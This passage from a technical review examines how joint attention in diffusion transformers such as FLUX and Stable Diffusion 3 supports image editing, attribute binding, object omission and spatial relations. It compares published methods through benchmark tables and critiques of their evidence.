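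|---|---|---|
| Image-reads-image | source | source |
| Image-reads-text | source | new prompt |
| Text-reads-image | new prompt | source |
| Text-reads-text | new prompt | new prompt |

The new prompt's tokens don't have to match those in the old prompt, so the two prompts can differ in length and subject. Replacing only the image-to-image attention scores produced almost the same pictures, but it prevented the use of optimized attention code and could make generation up to three times slower.

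The replacement lasts for the first 20% of the steps and covers every block in the standard models. In models that take only four steps, replacing every block during a single step could make the result nearly identical to the source, so Shin and colleagues replace only the first 38 blocks in FLUX.1-schnell and the first 30 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. The five cleanest blocks provide masks for optional *local blending*. During the first half of sampling, blending copies the source latents into the new picture everywhere outside the mask.

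They tested the replacement without blending on 60 pairs of prompts. One baseline used the new prompt from the start with the same noise, and another switched from the old prompt to the new one after 20% of the steps. A lower LPIPS score means the result is closer to the source, and a higher CLIP score means it matches the new prompt better.

| Model | LPIPS: new prompt from start | LPIPS: prompt switch | LPIPS: replacement | CLIP: new prompt from start | CLIP: prompt switch | CLIP: replacement |
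|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3 Medium | 0.594 | 0.325 | 0.380 | 0.377 | 0.344 | 0.359 |
| SD 3.5 Large | 0.557 | 0.306 | 0.418 | 0.388 | 0.363 | 0.377 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.579 | 0.251 | 0.369 | 0.359 | 0.311 | 0.339 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.508 | 0.116 | 0.279 | 0.380 | 0.289 | 0.333 |

Replacement falls between the baselines on both measures. In FLUX.1-dev it recovers 58% of the CLIP score lost by switching prompts, but loses 36% of the gain in similarity. This is a good tradeoff, but the table includes only one switching time, and an earlier switch might do as well. In a study with 96 participants, replacement gave the best balance between the requested change and the original content.

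Editing a photograph first requires *inversion*, which runs the sampler backwards to find noise from which the model can regenerate the photograph. The next table gives results on PIE-Bench, a benchmark of 700 edits. PSNR measures how well the edit preserves the background, and higher is better in both columns.

| Method | Model | Background PSNR | CLIP match with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-Prompt with PnP inversion | Stable Diffusion 1.4 (U-Net) | 27.28 | 25.34 |
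| RF inversion alone | FLUX.1-dev | 23.73 | 24.56 |
| RF inversion with replacement, strict mask | FLUX.1-dev | 24.79 | 24.62 |
| RF inversion with replacement, loose mask | FLUX.1-dev | 19.92 | 25.43 |

With a strict mask, the method improves on RF inversion alone, but the old U-Net combination still beats it on both measures. Shin and colleagues attribute this to the inversion method and the benchmark, whose simple, low-resolution images suit Stable Diffusion 1.4. Switching to PnP inversion also helped the U-Net methods considerably, so the comparison is weak evidence about which architecture's attention is easier to edit.

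The method can't change a subject's pose while preserving its identity, as some U-Net methods can, and it sometimes fails to change colours or the rough layout. The pose failure makes sense because the source's queries and keys determine which patches attend to one another, which tends to preserve the old arrangement.

### Copying keys and values in vital blocks

Stable Flow, by Avrahami and colleagues, had already handled changes of pose by keeping the new picture's queries and replacing its image keys and values with the source's. *FreeFlux* later made the same replacement for changes of pose, but Stable Flow makes it only in the vital blocks.

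Injecting into all blocks made FLUX copy the source and ignore the new prompt, while injecting into the non-vital blocks preserved much less of the source. The method still worked with 20% of the vital blocks left out, but identities and backgrounds changed when more were left out.

Avrahami and colleagues explain this by the balance between text and image in joint attention. They edited an image of a man so that he held an avocado. In the vital blocks, image tokens where the avocado should appear attended strongly to the word "avocado", while other image tokens attended mostly to the image. In the non-vital blocks, image tokens attended mostly to the image even where the avocado should appear. This would explain why injection into all blocks suppresses the edit. But it doesn't explain why injection into the non-vital blocks preserves so little of the source, since tokens that attend mostly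 to source features should copy them. Perhaps those blocks contribute too little to the picture for the injected features to matter.

A vision-language model judged that 83% of Stable Flow's edits matched the prompt and that 62% changed only what the prompt required. SDEdit, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a new prompt, scored 87% and 22% using FLUX, the same image generator as Stable Flow. MagicBrush, a model trained on editing instructions, matched the prompt most often (88%), but only 47% of its edits changed nothing else. MagicBrush and the remaining baselines used older image generators, so their scores depend on the generator as well as the editing method.

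FLUX itself also contributes to the stability. Given the same noise and slightly different prompts, SDXL produced different dogs and cats, while FLUX's images changed much less, even without injection. Photographs were harder, and even with 1,000 steps, inversion reconstructed a dog's eyes and legs poorly until Avrahami and colleagues multiplied the starting latents by 1.15.

### Zeroing parts of the matrix

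*QK-Edit* removed model components one at a time to decide what to replace. In HunyuanVideo, skipping an attention layer changed the spatial arrangement, while skipping a feed-forward layer had a negligible effect. The paper therefore focused on attention and set each part of FLUX's attention matrix to zero in turn. FLUX failed to produce a proper image when image tokens couldn't attend to text tokens, but blocking attention from text tokens to image tokens made almost no visible difference.

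The failure shows that the network needs attention from image tokens to text tokens, but a missing prompt can't fully explain the failure, because FLUX can generate a coherent picture from an empty prompt. Zeroing this attention also cuts image tokens off from padding and from the attention sinks among the text tokens. If the edit zeroes weights after the softmax, it also shrinks each image token's attention output. If it zeroes scores before the softmax, it doesn't remove the attention, because a score of zero still receives weight.

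Zeroing the text tokens' attention to the image had a small effect, but this may not hold for other models. In the one-step test on Qwen-Image, an apple disappeared when the template tokens couldn't attend to the image in the first two blocks. That test blocked attention for only a few text tokens and may have redistributed their attention weight, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Later experiments examine what image content the text tokens take in.

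*QK-Edit* then makes the same replacement as Shin and colleagues, using the source's image queries and keys for the first 30% of steps in FLUX. It argues that an edit must replace both image-reads-image and image-reads-text attention. But Shin and colleagues got nearly identical pictures by replacing image-reads-image scores alone, which counts against this claim. The replacement also changes text-reads-image attention, which *QK-Edit* treats as harmless because zeroing that part had little effect.

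On PIE-Bench, *QK-Edit* scored 0.264 for matching the prompt and 0.776 for preserving structure. RF-Solver, which copies values, scored 0.257 and 0.769, so *QK-Edit*'s advantage is small.

A comparison of replacements in HunyuanVideo shows more about what queries, keys and values contribute:

- Replacing queries and keys gave the best compromise between the old structure and the new prompt.
- Replacing values, with or without keys, preserved more of the source but sometimes blocked the edit.
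- Replacing only queries or only keys followed the prompt but often lost the source's structure.

The last result makes sense, because a source query won't necessarily match the new picture's keys. The numerical evidence is weaker than the examples. On 43 long, high-resolution videos, replacing queries and keys scored 20.08 on PickScore, a model of human preference, and replacing only values scored 19.94. The other metric was consistency between frames, so neither measures whether the edit preserved the source.

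### Adding a direction to the attention output

Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag (2024), in *FluxSpace*, leave the attention weights alone and change what the layer returns. In each of FLUX.1-dev's double-stream blocks, they compute the attention output three times for the same image tokens: o with the original prompt, o_edit with a short prompt such as "eyeglasses", and o_empty with no prompt. They remove the part of o_edit that points along o_empty and add a multiple of the rest:

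d = o_edit − [(o_edit · o_empty) / ‖o_empty‖²] · o_empty

ô = o + λ · d

If o_edit is (4, 3) and o_empty is (2, 0), then d is (0, 3). The subtraction is meant to remove what the layer would contribute without any text and leave the effect of the word. A mask built from attention to the edit prompt limits the change to the relevant patches.

In a test on 60 images, the scale λ was 5 for eyeglasses and 8 for smiles. Participants rated the edits 4.19 out of 5, compared with 3.34 for the best of four other methods. For eyeglasses, the edits were more similar to the original than those of LEDITS++, a method that uses SDXL (0.940 compared with 0.918), but they matched the text less well (0.318 compared with 0.372). The mask also contributes to these results, since adding sunglasses without it altered the person's expression. The results support the claim that attention outputs contain usable directions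 for attributes, but they don't show that each direction affects only one attribute.

Dalva and colleagues change overall style by editing the pooled embedding and using the edited version to modulate only the text tokens. This could turn a portrait into a comic without directly editing the attention outputs. Because the image tokens kept their original modulation, the new style must have reached them through the text keys and values in joint attention. AdaLN on the text tokens can therefore influence the image indirectly.

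*SAM-Flow* (2026) uses attention only to choose where to edit. In both Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, it generates a preliminary image, finds the relevant regions from its word maps, and changes the latents only in those regions.

### Successful edits as evidence

Replacing the image queries and keys with the source's shows that the source's attention pattern is enough to impose much of its layout on a new picture, but not that the layout normally originates in that pattern. The source's queries already reflect its noise and everything earlier blocks have added to the residual stream, so the replacement may transfer a layout that the network determined elsewhere.

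An edit can also work through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. *FluxSpace* adds a direction at five to eight times its original size, which may push the attention output outside the range seen in training. Later blocks may turn this output into glasses even if they normally produce glasses in response to a different signal. Local blending is a clearer case because it preserves the background by copying latents, so we can't learn from it how attention preserves the background.

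Comparing variants of a method is more informative than knowing that the method works, because the comparisons show that the kind of token and the choice of block matter. Copying the text projections as well as the image projections makes edits less stable, and injection into vital blocks works where injection into all blocks or only non-vital ones fails. A more direct test of the U-Net claim that word attention maps control composition would copy only the attention scores from image queries to text keys between two runs with different noise, using prompts whose tokens line up. If the objects moved to their positions in the source image, these maps could control composition in joint attention too.

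## Binding, missing objects and circuits (from 2025)

Given the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup", a model must draw both objects and give each one the right colour, and researchers call this matching of colours to objects *binding*. Stable Diffusion 3 is better at drawing such prompts than the U-Nets, but it still fails often. Some researchers blame the balance of attention between text and image, while others look at what the text tokens contain.

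### Outnumbered text tokens

FLUX.1 has 4,096 image tokens at 1024 × 1024 pixels and 512 text tokens. Lv, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Modal Interaction in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, argue that the image tokens drown out the text in the shared softmax. If every attention score were equal, text would get

512 / (512 + 4,096) = 11%

of an image token's attention. Most of those 512 tokens are padding, so a prompt of 20 tokens would get 20 / 4,608, or about 0.4%.

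Training determines the scores, so equal scores are only a baseline. Text would get half of the attention if its scores were higher by ln 8, or about 2.1, and the network could learn such an offset. *Seg4Diff* found that image tokens in Stable Diffusion 3 give text far more than its proportional share. Lv and colleagues measured less attention to text in joint attention than in cross-attention, but this is expected because cross-attention has no image keys to compete with text. Attending only to text in cross-attention also doesn't prevent mistakes. SDXL's U-Net does this and did worse on colour attribution than Stable Diffusion 3, though their training captions also differed.

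The second argument is that text should count for more in the early steps, which settle the layout, but the query and key matrices are the same at every timestep. That is true of the matrices, but AdaLN rescales their inputs according to the timestep, so the balance between text and image can still shift during sampling.

### Reweighting the text scores

Their method, TACA, multiplies the scores between image queries and text keys by a factor γ before the softmax. For a text token with score s_j, the weight becomes

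exp(γ · s_j) / [Σ over text exp(γ · s_k) + Σ over image exp(s_k)]

TACA multiplies text scores by 1.2 for the first three of 30 steps and leaves them unchanged after that. A score of 5 becomes 6, which multiplies that token's softmax term by 2.7. The term grows by 22% for a score of 1, stays the same for a score of 0, and shrinks by a third for a score of −2. TACA therefore changes the total attention to text and also sharpens the differences between words. Adding the same constant to every text score would be a cleaner test of the imbalance argument.

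TACA alone sometimes caused faults such as floating bowls, so Lv and colleagues also trained a LoRA (small matrices added to the attention layers) on 10,000 captioned images. The table gives T2I-CompBench scores for FLUX.1-dev on 100 prompts per category.

| Version | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.798 | 0.591 | 0.755 | 0.193 |
| With the LoRA but no reweighting | 0.805 | 0.592 | 0.759 | 0.187 |
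| TACA, γ = 1.2 | 0.839 | 0.634 | 0.790 | 0.207 |
| TACA, γ = 1.3 | 0.787 | 0.650 | 0.766 | 0.225 |

The LoRA contributes little by itself, so the reweighting matters. On the full benchmark, the spatial score rose from 0.207 to 0.241 in FLUX and from 0.209 to 0.268 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Stronger classifier-free guidance instead lowered the spatial score in FLUX. In a study with 50 participants, TACA's images won 82% of comparisons on how well they matched the prompt.

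TACA's gain in colour is less certain. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Baek, Lew and colleagues, 2026) reports that TACA, run as a baseline, lowered FLUX's colour score from 0.792 to 0.774 and raised its shape and texture scores by about 0.01.

### Text keys when an object is missing

Baek and colleagues looked in the text tokens for signs that an object would be missing from the image. They generated images with FLUX.1-dev from GenEval prompts such as "a photo of a car and a book", and had two automatic labellers check the finished images for each object. For each of FLUX's 1,368 attention heads, they trained a linear probe to predict from the key vector for "car" whether the car would appear.

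The probes were trained only on the middle timesteps. At the earliest steps, the predicted image agreed with the final label 41% of the time, because objects that would appear later were still missing. At the middle steps, it agreed 96.5% of the time.

Probes in the early layers performed near chance, while the best head in the middle layers reached 91%. This suggests that the information comes from the image through text-reads-image attention. If the probes had only learned which objects FLUX tends to leave out, the word itself would have been enough, and probes in the early layers should have done well too.

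The intervention uses the 300 most accurate heads, all above 80%. For each head, the team subtracted the average key for objects that appeared from the average key for objects that didn't, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction θ. During the first 15 of 30 steps, they shift the object's key towards "missing":

k ← k + α · σ · θ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the keys along θ, and α is 5 in FLUX. The team extended GenEval's prompts to as many as six objects and measured the share of images that passed:

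| Change to FLUX | Two objects | Four | Six | Average, two to six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| TACA | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Shift towards "missing" | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Shift in a random direction | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Shift towards "present" | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Shift in the 300 least accurate heads | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

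The direction matters, because reversing it makes FLUX leave out more objects. But a random direction gives about 40% of the average gain and does as well as TACA, so part of the benefit comes from disturbing these heads in any direction. The same method raised the average in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.55 to 0.64.

A more specific test used 100 images in which FLUX had left out an object. Shifting the missing object's key brought the object back in 70% of cases, while shifting the keys of objects already present did so in 14%. The effect therefore depends mostly on which word's key is shifted.

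Baek and colleagues describe the method as making the model aware of the omission. A simpler explanation is possible, because a key affects the output only through attention. The shift changes a query q's score for the word by

α · σ · (q · θ) / √d

If image queries tend to point along θ, the shift works by increasing attention to the word, which makes the method similar to Attend-and-Excite but without the need to optimize the latents. Measuring attention to the word before and after the shift would test this. If so, FLUX may already weakly correct for missing objects by attending more to words whose objects are absent from the image, though feedback from image to text could also keep an object missing.

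The method can overshoot and produce extra copies of an object. It also helped with attributes, although the probes were trained only on objects. Also shifting the keys for attribute words raised FLUX's shape score on T2I-CompBench from 0.500 to 0.582, but its colour score only from 0.792 to 0.801.

### Rare combinations

A model may also fail because the words in a prompt rarely occur together. In *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2025) show a model that can draw "a child riding a swing" but not "a carrot riding a swing". They suggest that the prompt's token vectors are too close together for the model to keep rare meanings distinct.

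The ToRA method uses principal component analysis to split the text vectors into a few large components and many small ones, separately at every block and timestep. It multiplies the large components by a factor σ above 1 to spread the tokens out, then rotates the small ones towards the difference between the prompt's embedding and that of an empty prompt. The rotation guards against drift away from this direction. In a test with 500 seeds, spreading alone caused such drift about a quarter of the time, and those images often lacked the unusual element.

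The spreading step may work differently from how Kang and colleagues describe it. Let p be the part of a token vector in the large components and r the rest. Layer norm ignores overall scale, so

LN(σp + r) = LN(p + r/σ)

The next attention layer therefore receives the same text input as if ToRA had shrunk the small components. Enlarging p also makes it larger relative to later updates in the residual stream, much as in TexTailor. ToRA may help because of either effect rather than the tokens' spacing.

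ToRA adds no training data, so its examples support the claim that the model could already draw these combinations, but they don't show that the vectors' spacing prevented it from doing so.

### A two-step circuit for spatial relations

In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small models, because large ones are hard to analyse, on a task they could check exactly. Each of the 10,000 training images shows a red shape and a blue shape, with a caption such as "red square is above blue circle". The captions cover eight directions in several wordings and often leave out the colours.

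The models use cross-attention, as PixArt-α does, so text tokens don't change inside the network. The largest has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The text encoders tested included T5 and one that gave every token a fixed random vector plus a code for its position in the caption. Random vectors carry no meaning or context, so the image model has to work out the relation itself. Without the position code, it got the relation right only 21% of the time, because "red square above blue circle" and "blue circle above red square" contain the same words.

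With random vectors and the place code, the largest model places the first object using two heads in sequence:

1. In layer 2, head 8 matches image positions with the relation word. For "above", attention to the word is strongest at the top of the image and fades towards the bottom. The head's output marks the strongly attending patches as the place for the first object.
2. In layer 4, head 3 makes the marked patches attend to the word for the first shape, such as "square", and its output supplies the shape.

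The first head is active from the first sampling step, when the image is still only noise. The second becomes active around steps 4 to 8 of 14.

Removing the first head's attention to relation words lowered relation accuracy from 67% to 33%, and removing the second head's attention to object words lowered shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. The same removals in other heads had little effect. To test the order in which the two heads act, Wang and colleagues added the first head's output to bare position codes and passed the result to the second head. The positions marked by this output then attended to "square", while without it there was no clear pattern. This experiment provides unusually direct evidence for a circuit because it tests the connection between the heads, in addition to the evidence that each head matters.

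### What T5 changes

The model trained with T5 reached similar accuracy in a different way. Hiding the relation word from the image tokens had little effect. Hiding the second shape word lowered accuracy on shapes, binding and relations by about 50%, and hiding the first lowered accuracy on relations by 15%. T5 has already mixed the sentence's content into each token, so the token for "circle" in "square is above circle" also contains information about "above".

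The team described the vector for the second shape word as a sum:

v = v(second shape) + v(second colour) + v(first shape) + v(relation)

The relation part accounts for 12% of the variance in T5's output and 21% of the variance in the output of the small network that adapts the text for the image model. Subtracting the vector for "lower left" and adding three times the vector for "lower right" moved the objects to match the new relation and kept their shapes and colours. One or two heads then turn the relation part into a gradient across the image, like the one the relation word produces in the other model.

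This complicates the U-Net practice of strengthening attention to a neglected word. In this model, extra attention to "above" would do little, because the image model gets the relation from the word "circle".

### One extra word

The two circuits respond very differently to small changes in wording. The table shows the percentage of the time that the largest models got the relation right, by the looser of two criteria. Only the first row uses the format of the training captions. The last column is for a model trained with CLIP.

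| Prompt format | Random vectors | T5 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| square is above circle | 84.3 | 80.8 | 75.9 |
| square is above the circle | 86.2 | 49.8 | 78.2 |
| the square is above the circle | 83.3 | 52.9 | 79.4 |
| square above circle | 82.3 | 60.8 | 76.2 |
| square above the circle | 84.2 | 40.0 | 76.8 |

Adding "the" before the second object barely affects the model's ability to draw both objects in the right colours, but it ruins the spatial relation between them when the encoder is T5. The added word changes T5's vector for "circle" partly along the directions that encode relations, so the image model receives the wrong relation. In 128-pixel images, adding the word shifted the first object to the left of the second by an average of 34 pixels, although the prompts covered all eight spatial directions.

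Wang and colleagues conclude that taking the relation and the object from one token makes a model fragile. The CLIP model is evidence against this as a general rule, because its accuracy doesn't fall even though it also depends mainly on the second shape word and hardly at all on the relation word. The fragility seems to depend on how an encoder's vectors respond to "the", and on training captions that never put "the" before an object. A large model trained on varied captions would have learned to handle such changes.

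Evidence from a large pretrained model is limited to PixArt-Σ, a later model in the PixArt family, which handled only 8 of 30 object pairs reasonably well. For its best prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human", the relation word mattered most, but the nouns also carried some of the information, which looks like a mixture of the two circuits.

### Transcoders for FLUX

Studying the heads of a small model doesn't show which intermediate concepts FLUX uses. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, June 2026) traced these concepts through the feed-forward layers of FLUX.1-schnell, using a method from language-model research.

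A *transcoder* is a wide substitute for a feed-forward layer. It takes the same input x and learns to predict the layer's output from a small number of active *features*:

z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

output ≈ W_dec · z + b_dec

The team trained separate transcoders for image and text tokens in the first 16 double-stream blocks. Each transcoder has 49,152 possible features for vectors of 3,072 numbers, and a training penalty keeps most of them at zero. The timestep also adjusts x first. A *sparse autoencoder*, the more common tool, reconstructs a layer's activations from themselves, so it can find features but doesn't show how a feature before the feed-forward layer leads to one after it.

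An *attribution graph* then shows what makes one feature active, such as a feature for red areas in block 10:

1. Run FLUX on a prompt and choose the feature, an image patch and a timestep.
2. Replace each feed-forward layer with its transcoder plus the transcoder's error, so that the output stays exactly the same.
3. Hold the attention weights and the layer norm divisors at their values from this run. With the set of active features also fixed, everything that remains is linear.
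4. Compute each earlier feature's contribution, which is its activation times its effect on the chosen feature per unit of activation.
5. Repeat for the most influential sources, then merge positions and drop weak links.

When the prompt is "a white stop sign", features on the words "stop sign" add to the red feature and features for "white" subtract from it. The additions are larger, so FLUX draws a red sign.

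### How much the graphs explain

Before pruning, the contributions add up exactly to the feature's input, apart from a constant, because the transcoders' errors count as sources. In pruned graphs for image features, named features account for 46% of the total, errors for 30% and the raw inputs for 12%, and pruning removes the rest. In those for text features, named features account for 84%.

The graphs also take the attention weights as given, so they can show that "stop sign" affected a patch but not why the patch attended to it. The graphs leave out the last three double-stream blocks and all 38 single-stream blocks, though Mazur and colleagues judge their interventions on the finished image, which depends on all of those blocks.

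In the graphs, text sources supplied 90% of the attribution at the first of four steps and 5% at the last. FLUX.1-dev showed a similar shift, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium a smaller one. This is evidence against the view that these models can't adjust the influence of text to the timestep, although image sources can contribute little while the image is still noise.

### Interventions on features

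To test a graph, the team multiplies a feature's activation by a factor and generates the image again. The factors are large. Setting a feature to −30 times its value does much more than switch it off, and can push the network outside its usual range. In one control, however, two features with little influence in a graph left all 85 images unchanged at −30. Raters who didn't know which change had produced an image judged the results:

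| Change in FLUX.1-schnell | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the text features for "cat" in steps 1 and 2 | Cat gone in 72% | Steps 3 and 4: 0% |
| Suppress dog features and invert a text feature that holds back cat features | Dog becomes a cat in 36% | Dog features alone: 3% |
| Strengthen "right" and suppress "left" | Red object moves to the right half in 85% | Suppress "left" alone: 39% |
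| Strengthen red text features in prompts with a red and a blue object | Blue object turns red in 25% | Surroundings turn red: 62.5% |
| Strengthen features for emptiness in prompts such as "a room without a cat" | Cat absent in 12.5% | No change: 8.75% |

The third row is the most relevant to binding. The features for "left" and "right" are active on those words, and the graph for a red house includes whichever direction the prompt gives the house. FLUX.1-schnell gets its text tokens from T5, but unlike the small T5 model, it evidently uses the relation words. The fourth row is weaker evidence about how colours leak between objects, because the extra red usually went into the background.

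The last row shows the opposite failure, where an object appears although the prompt excludes it. Suppressing the features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80 images. The text tokens contained features for emptiness, but these had little influence on whether FLUX drew the cat.

These cases came from an exploratory search through about 2,000 features and 150 graphs, so they may not be typical. The best-controlled test concerns objects with a usual colour, such as the white stop sign. Mazur and colleagues suppressed the same red feature each time, along with three text features that they chose in different ways. Each row covers 240 images, and the results are percentages.

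| Choice of the three text features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2 | 0.8 |
| None, red feature only | 56.2 | 0.0 |
| Most active on the prompt's words | 64.2 | 0.4 |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7 | 21.7 |
| Taken from the graph | 82.1 | 13.8 |

For colour, the advantage of the graph's features over features chosen because they are often active together was not statistically significant. The graph's features destroyed fewer objects, but when a vision-language model judged the same images, that gap shrank from 7.9 points to 2.5 and was no longer significant. The advantage was larger in FLUX.1-dev, where the same kind of judge found the requested colour in 82% of the cases that needed correcting, compared with 63% for features chosen by joint activity. In FLUX.1-schnell, the graph's features destroyed the strawberry in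 all 30 images for "a blue strawberry on a white plate", perhaps because red is part of what makes a strawberry recognizable.

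## What the image writes into the text stream (from 2026)

If FLUX has drawn an apple but no orange for "an apple and an orange", its text tokens attend to a picture with only an apple. The information they pick up could help later blocks add the orange or lead them to keep the scene as it is. Neither could happen in a U-Net, where the text takes in nothing from the image. Baek and colleagues had found that text keys in FLUX indicate whether an object is missing, but did not establish whether this feedback corrects the omission or preserves it. In *Images Talk Back*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

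Within each pass through the network, image tokens in later blocks attend to text tokens that already contain image information, which creates a feedback loop. The text stream starts over at every denoising step, so errors can pass from one step to the next only through the unfinished image.

### Moving messages between runs

Yang and colleagues use the term *message* for what the text tokens receive from the image in a block:

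B = A(text reads image) · V_image

They collected 400 pairs of runs without classifier-free guidance. Both runs in a pair used the same prompt but different noise, and only one produced an image that matched the prompt. They then repeated the failed run from its original noise and mixed in the successful run's messages at every block:

B ← (1 − λ) · B_failed + λ · B_successful

The replacement happens after the softmax, so it doesn't directly change that block's attention weights. As a control, they added random numbers to the message that changed it by as much as replacing it with the successful run's message would.

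| Message replaced in the failed run | Source of the new message | Steps | Failures that became successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-reads-image | successful run, λ = 1 | 1–40 | 67.5% |
| Text-reads-image | successful run, λ = 0.5 | 1–40 | 51.8% |
| Text-reads-image | random, λ = 0.5 | 1–40 | 1.3% |
| Text-reads-image | another failed run | 1–40 | 19.0% |
| Image-reads-text | successful run, λ = 1 | 1–40 | 18.5% |
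| Image-reads-text | successful run, λ = 1 | 1–8 | 37.8% |

Conversely, messages from failed runs turned 60.5% of successful runs into failures, so the feedback can help or harm depending on the image it comes from.

The control that uses another failed run as the donor is more informative than the random control because its message is realistic. Its 19% may include donors that failed in a different way, such as by drawing the orange but not the apple. Most of the effect still depends on whether the donor's image matches the prompt.

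The table is weaker evidence that text-reads-image messages matter more than image-reads-text messages. A text token stands for the same word in both runs, but a patch may show an apple in one and a wall in the other, so messages to patches transfer badly once the images have taken shape. The comparison is fairer early in sampling. Replacing text-reads-image messages only in steps 1–8 rescued roughly 45% of failures (about two thirds of the full number of rescues), compared with 37.8% for image-reads-text messages. Late replacements rarely changed the outcome.

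Replacing every message may also make the whole image more like the donor image, as repeated overwriting did in Turri and colleagues' experiments. The transplants therefore show that the messages can convey what is in a scene, but not that they specifically identify the missing object.

### Guidance away from stronger feedback

To test whether a model would do better with less feedback, Yang and colleagues developed *Semantic Feedback Guidance* (SFG). It runs the network a second time with stronger feedback and weaker attention to the text:

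O_text = A(text reads text) · V_text + (1 + a) · A(text reads image) · V_image

O_image = A(image reads image) · V_image + (1 − a) · A(image reads text) · V_text

Here a is between 0 and 1. The sampler then pushes the normal prediction v away from this altered one:

v̂ = v + ω · (v − v(altered))

Classifier-free guidance can add its own term. For images, SFG runs only in the first 20% of steps, so it requires about 20% more network evaluations when classifier-free guidance is off.

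The most informative test changes only the strength of the feedback, in both directions. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, guidance away from stronger feedback raised the GenEval score above its baseline of 0.348 in all 12 settings tried, while guidance away from weaker feedback lowered it in all 12, to about half the baseline in the worst case. This result can't be explained by the fact that guiding away from almost any damaged version of a network can improve images, because guidance would then have helped in both directions.

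A second measurement gives weaker support. The team calculated how the predicted velocity changes when the feedback shrinks slightly, and compared that with the change caused by a successful run's messages. In both models, the two changes were closer in direction than when random messages were used. However, the reported figure is only the difference between two cosine similarities, which can be positive even when the directions aren't similar.

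Feedback guidance throughout sampling rescued 72.0% of failures and disrupted 16.7% of successes on 500 further pairs from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. On two-object prompts, it rescued 61.5% and disrupted 26.4%. At the overall rates, guidance would lower the score on prompts that the model already gets right more than 81% of the time, although successes on easy prompts are probably harder to disrupt.

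The team also applied Baek and colleagues' probes to these runs. After the probes first indicated a missing object, they did so again in 75% of later steps without guidance and 28% with guidance. This supports the claim that omissions persist, but the probes are poor detectors for individual images. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 18% to 20% of successful runs, they caught only 41% to 50% of failures on a new seed.

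### How much of the benchmark gain comes from feedback

These are the GenEval scores without classifier-free guidance:

| Version | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.329 | 0.360 |
| SFG, attention to text only | 0.468 | 0.447 |
| SFG, feedback only | 0.562 | 0.628 |
| SFG, both | 0.581 | 0.685 |
| Best competing method | 0.560 | 0.555 |

Feedback accounts for most of the gain here. In a modified FLUX that works with ordinary classifier-free guidance, adding SFG to that guidance raised the score from 0.6661 to 0.7479. Counting rose from 0.646 to 0.817 and position from 0.185 to 0.303. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the score rose only from 0.689 to 0.711.

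The FLUX result is less direct evidence about feedback than the transplants and the reversal test are. It comes from the combined method, which also strengthens attention to the text, and the comparison with classifier-free guidance doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

Guidance can also do much more than weaken the feedback. For small changes, it is equivalent to multiplying the message by 1 − ω · a. The test on 500 pairs used a = 0.4 and ω = 8, which gives −2.2, so by this estimate guidance reverses the message. The approximation is unreliable at that strength, but the change is clearly not a mild reduction.

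A variant called iSFG is closer to the mechanism that the transplants suggest. It changes the ordinary pass directly, for instance by multiplying the message by 0.8 and the image-reads-text contribution by 1.2. With classifier-free guidance, it raised FLUX's score from 0.666 to 0.687, a quarter of the gain from SFG. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it raised the score from 0.689 to 0.705, about 70% of SFG's gain. Most of SFG's improvement in FLUX therefore requires its stronger extrapolation.

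### Why zeroing the feedback looked harmless

*QK-Edit* reported a negligible effect when it set text-reads-image attention to zero in FLUX. This may still be consistent with the transplant results, because zeroing the attention leaves the text tokens with the prompt's content, whereas a transplant gives them content from a different picture. The network may not need feedback from the image to produce a plausible picture, but misleading feedback can still change the result, for example by causing the network to leave out an orange.

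The two experiments also used different measures. *QK-Edit* compared example images by eye, while Yang and colleagues checked whether each image satisfied its prompt. An image can look normal but show three apples when the prompt asked for four. If weaker feedback improves prompt following, images should still look normal without it, so *QK-Edit*'s result fits Yang and colleagues' account. Scoring FLUX on GenEval without the feedback would show whether removing it completely helps as much as weakening it.

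### Prompt content lost with depth

The text tokens also lose information about the prompt as they pass through the network. *Prompt Reinjection* trained a classifier at each layer to label text tokens as nouns, adjectives, spatial relations, numbers or other words. Accuracy fell steadily with depth in Stable Diffusion 3, 3.5 and FLUX, most sharply for spatial relations. The paper attributes this to the training loss, which measures only the predicted image and doesn't directly reward preserving the prompt in the text tokens. The classifiers identify only the type of word, so their accuracy doesn't directly show whether deep layers still distinguish "left" from "right".

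The remedy adds text from an early layer back into every later block:

T_new = LN(T_late) + w · LN(T_early) · R

The matrix R rotates the early vectors to line up with the late ones, and a final step restores the late layer's original mean and scale. In Stable Diffusion 3, the early text comes from layer 1 and w is only 0.025, but the addition repeats in 22 layers. The table gives GenEval scores.

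| Model | Overall | With reinjection | Position | With reinjection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.679 | 0.706 | 0.215 | 0.250 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.718 | 0.764 | 0.258 | 0.320 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.661 | 0.699 | 0.195 | 0.253 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.876 | 0.893 | 0.755 | 0.803 |

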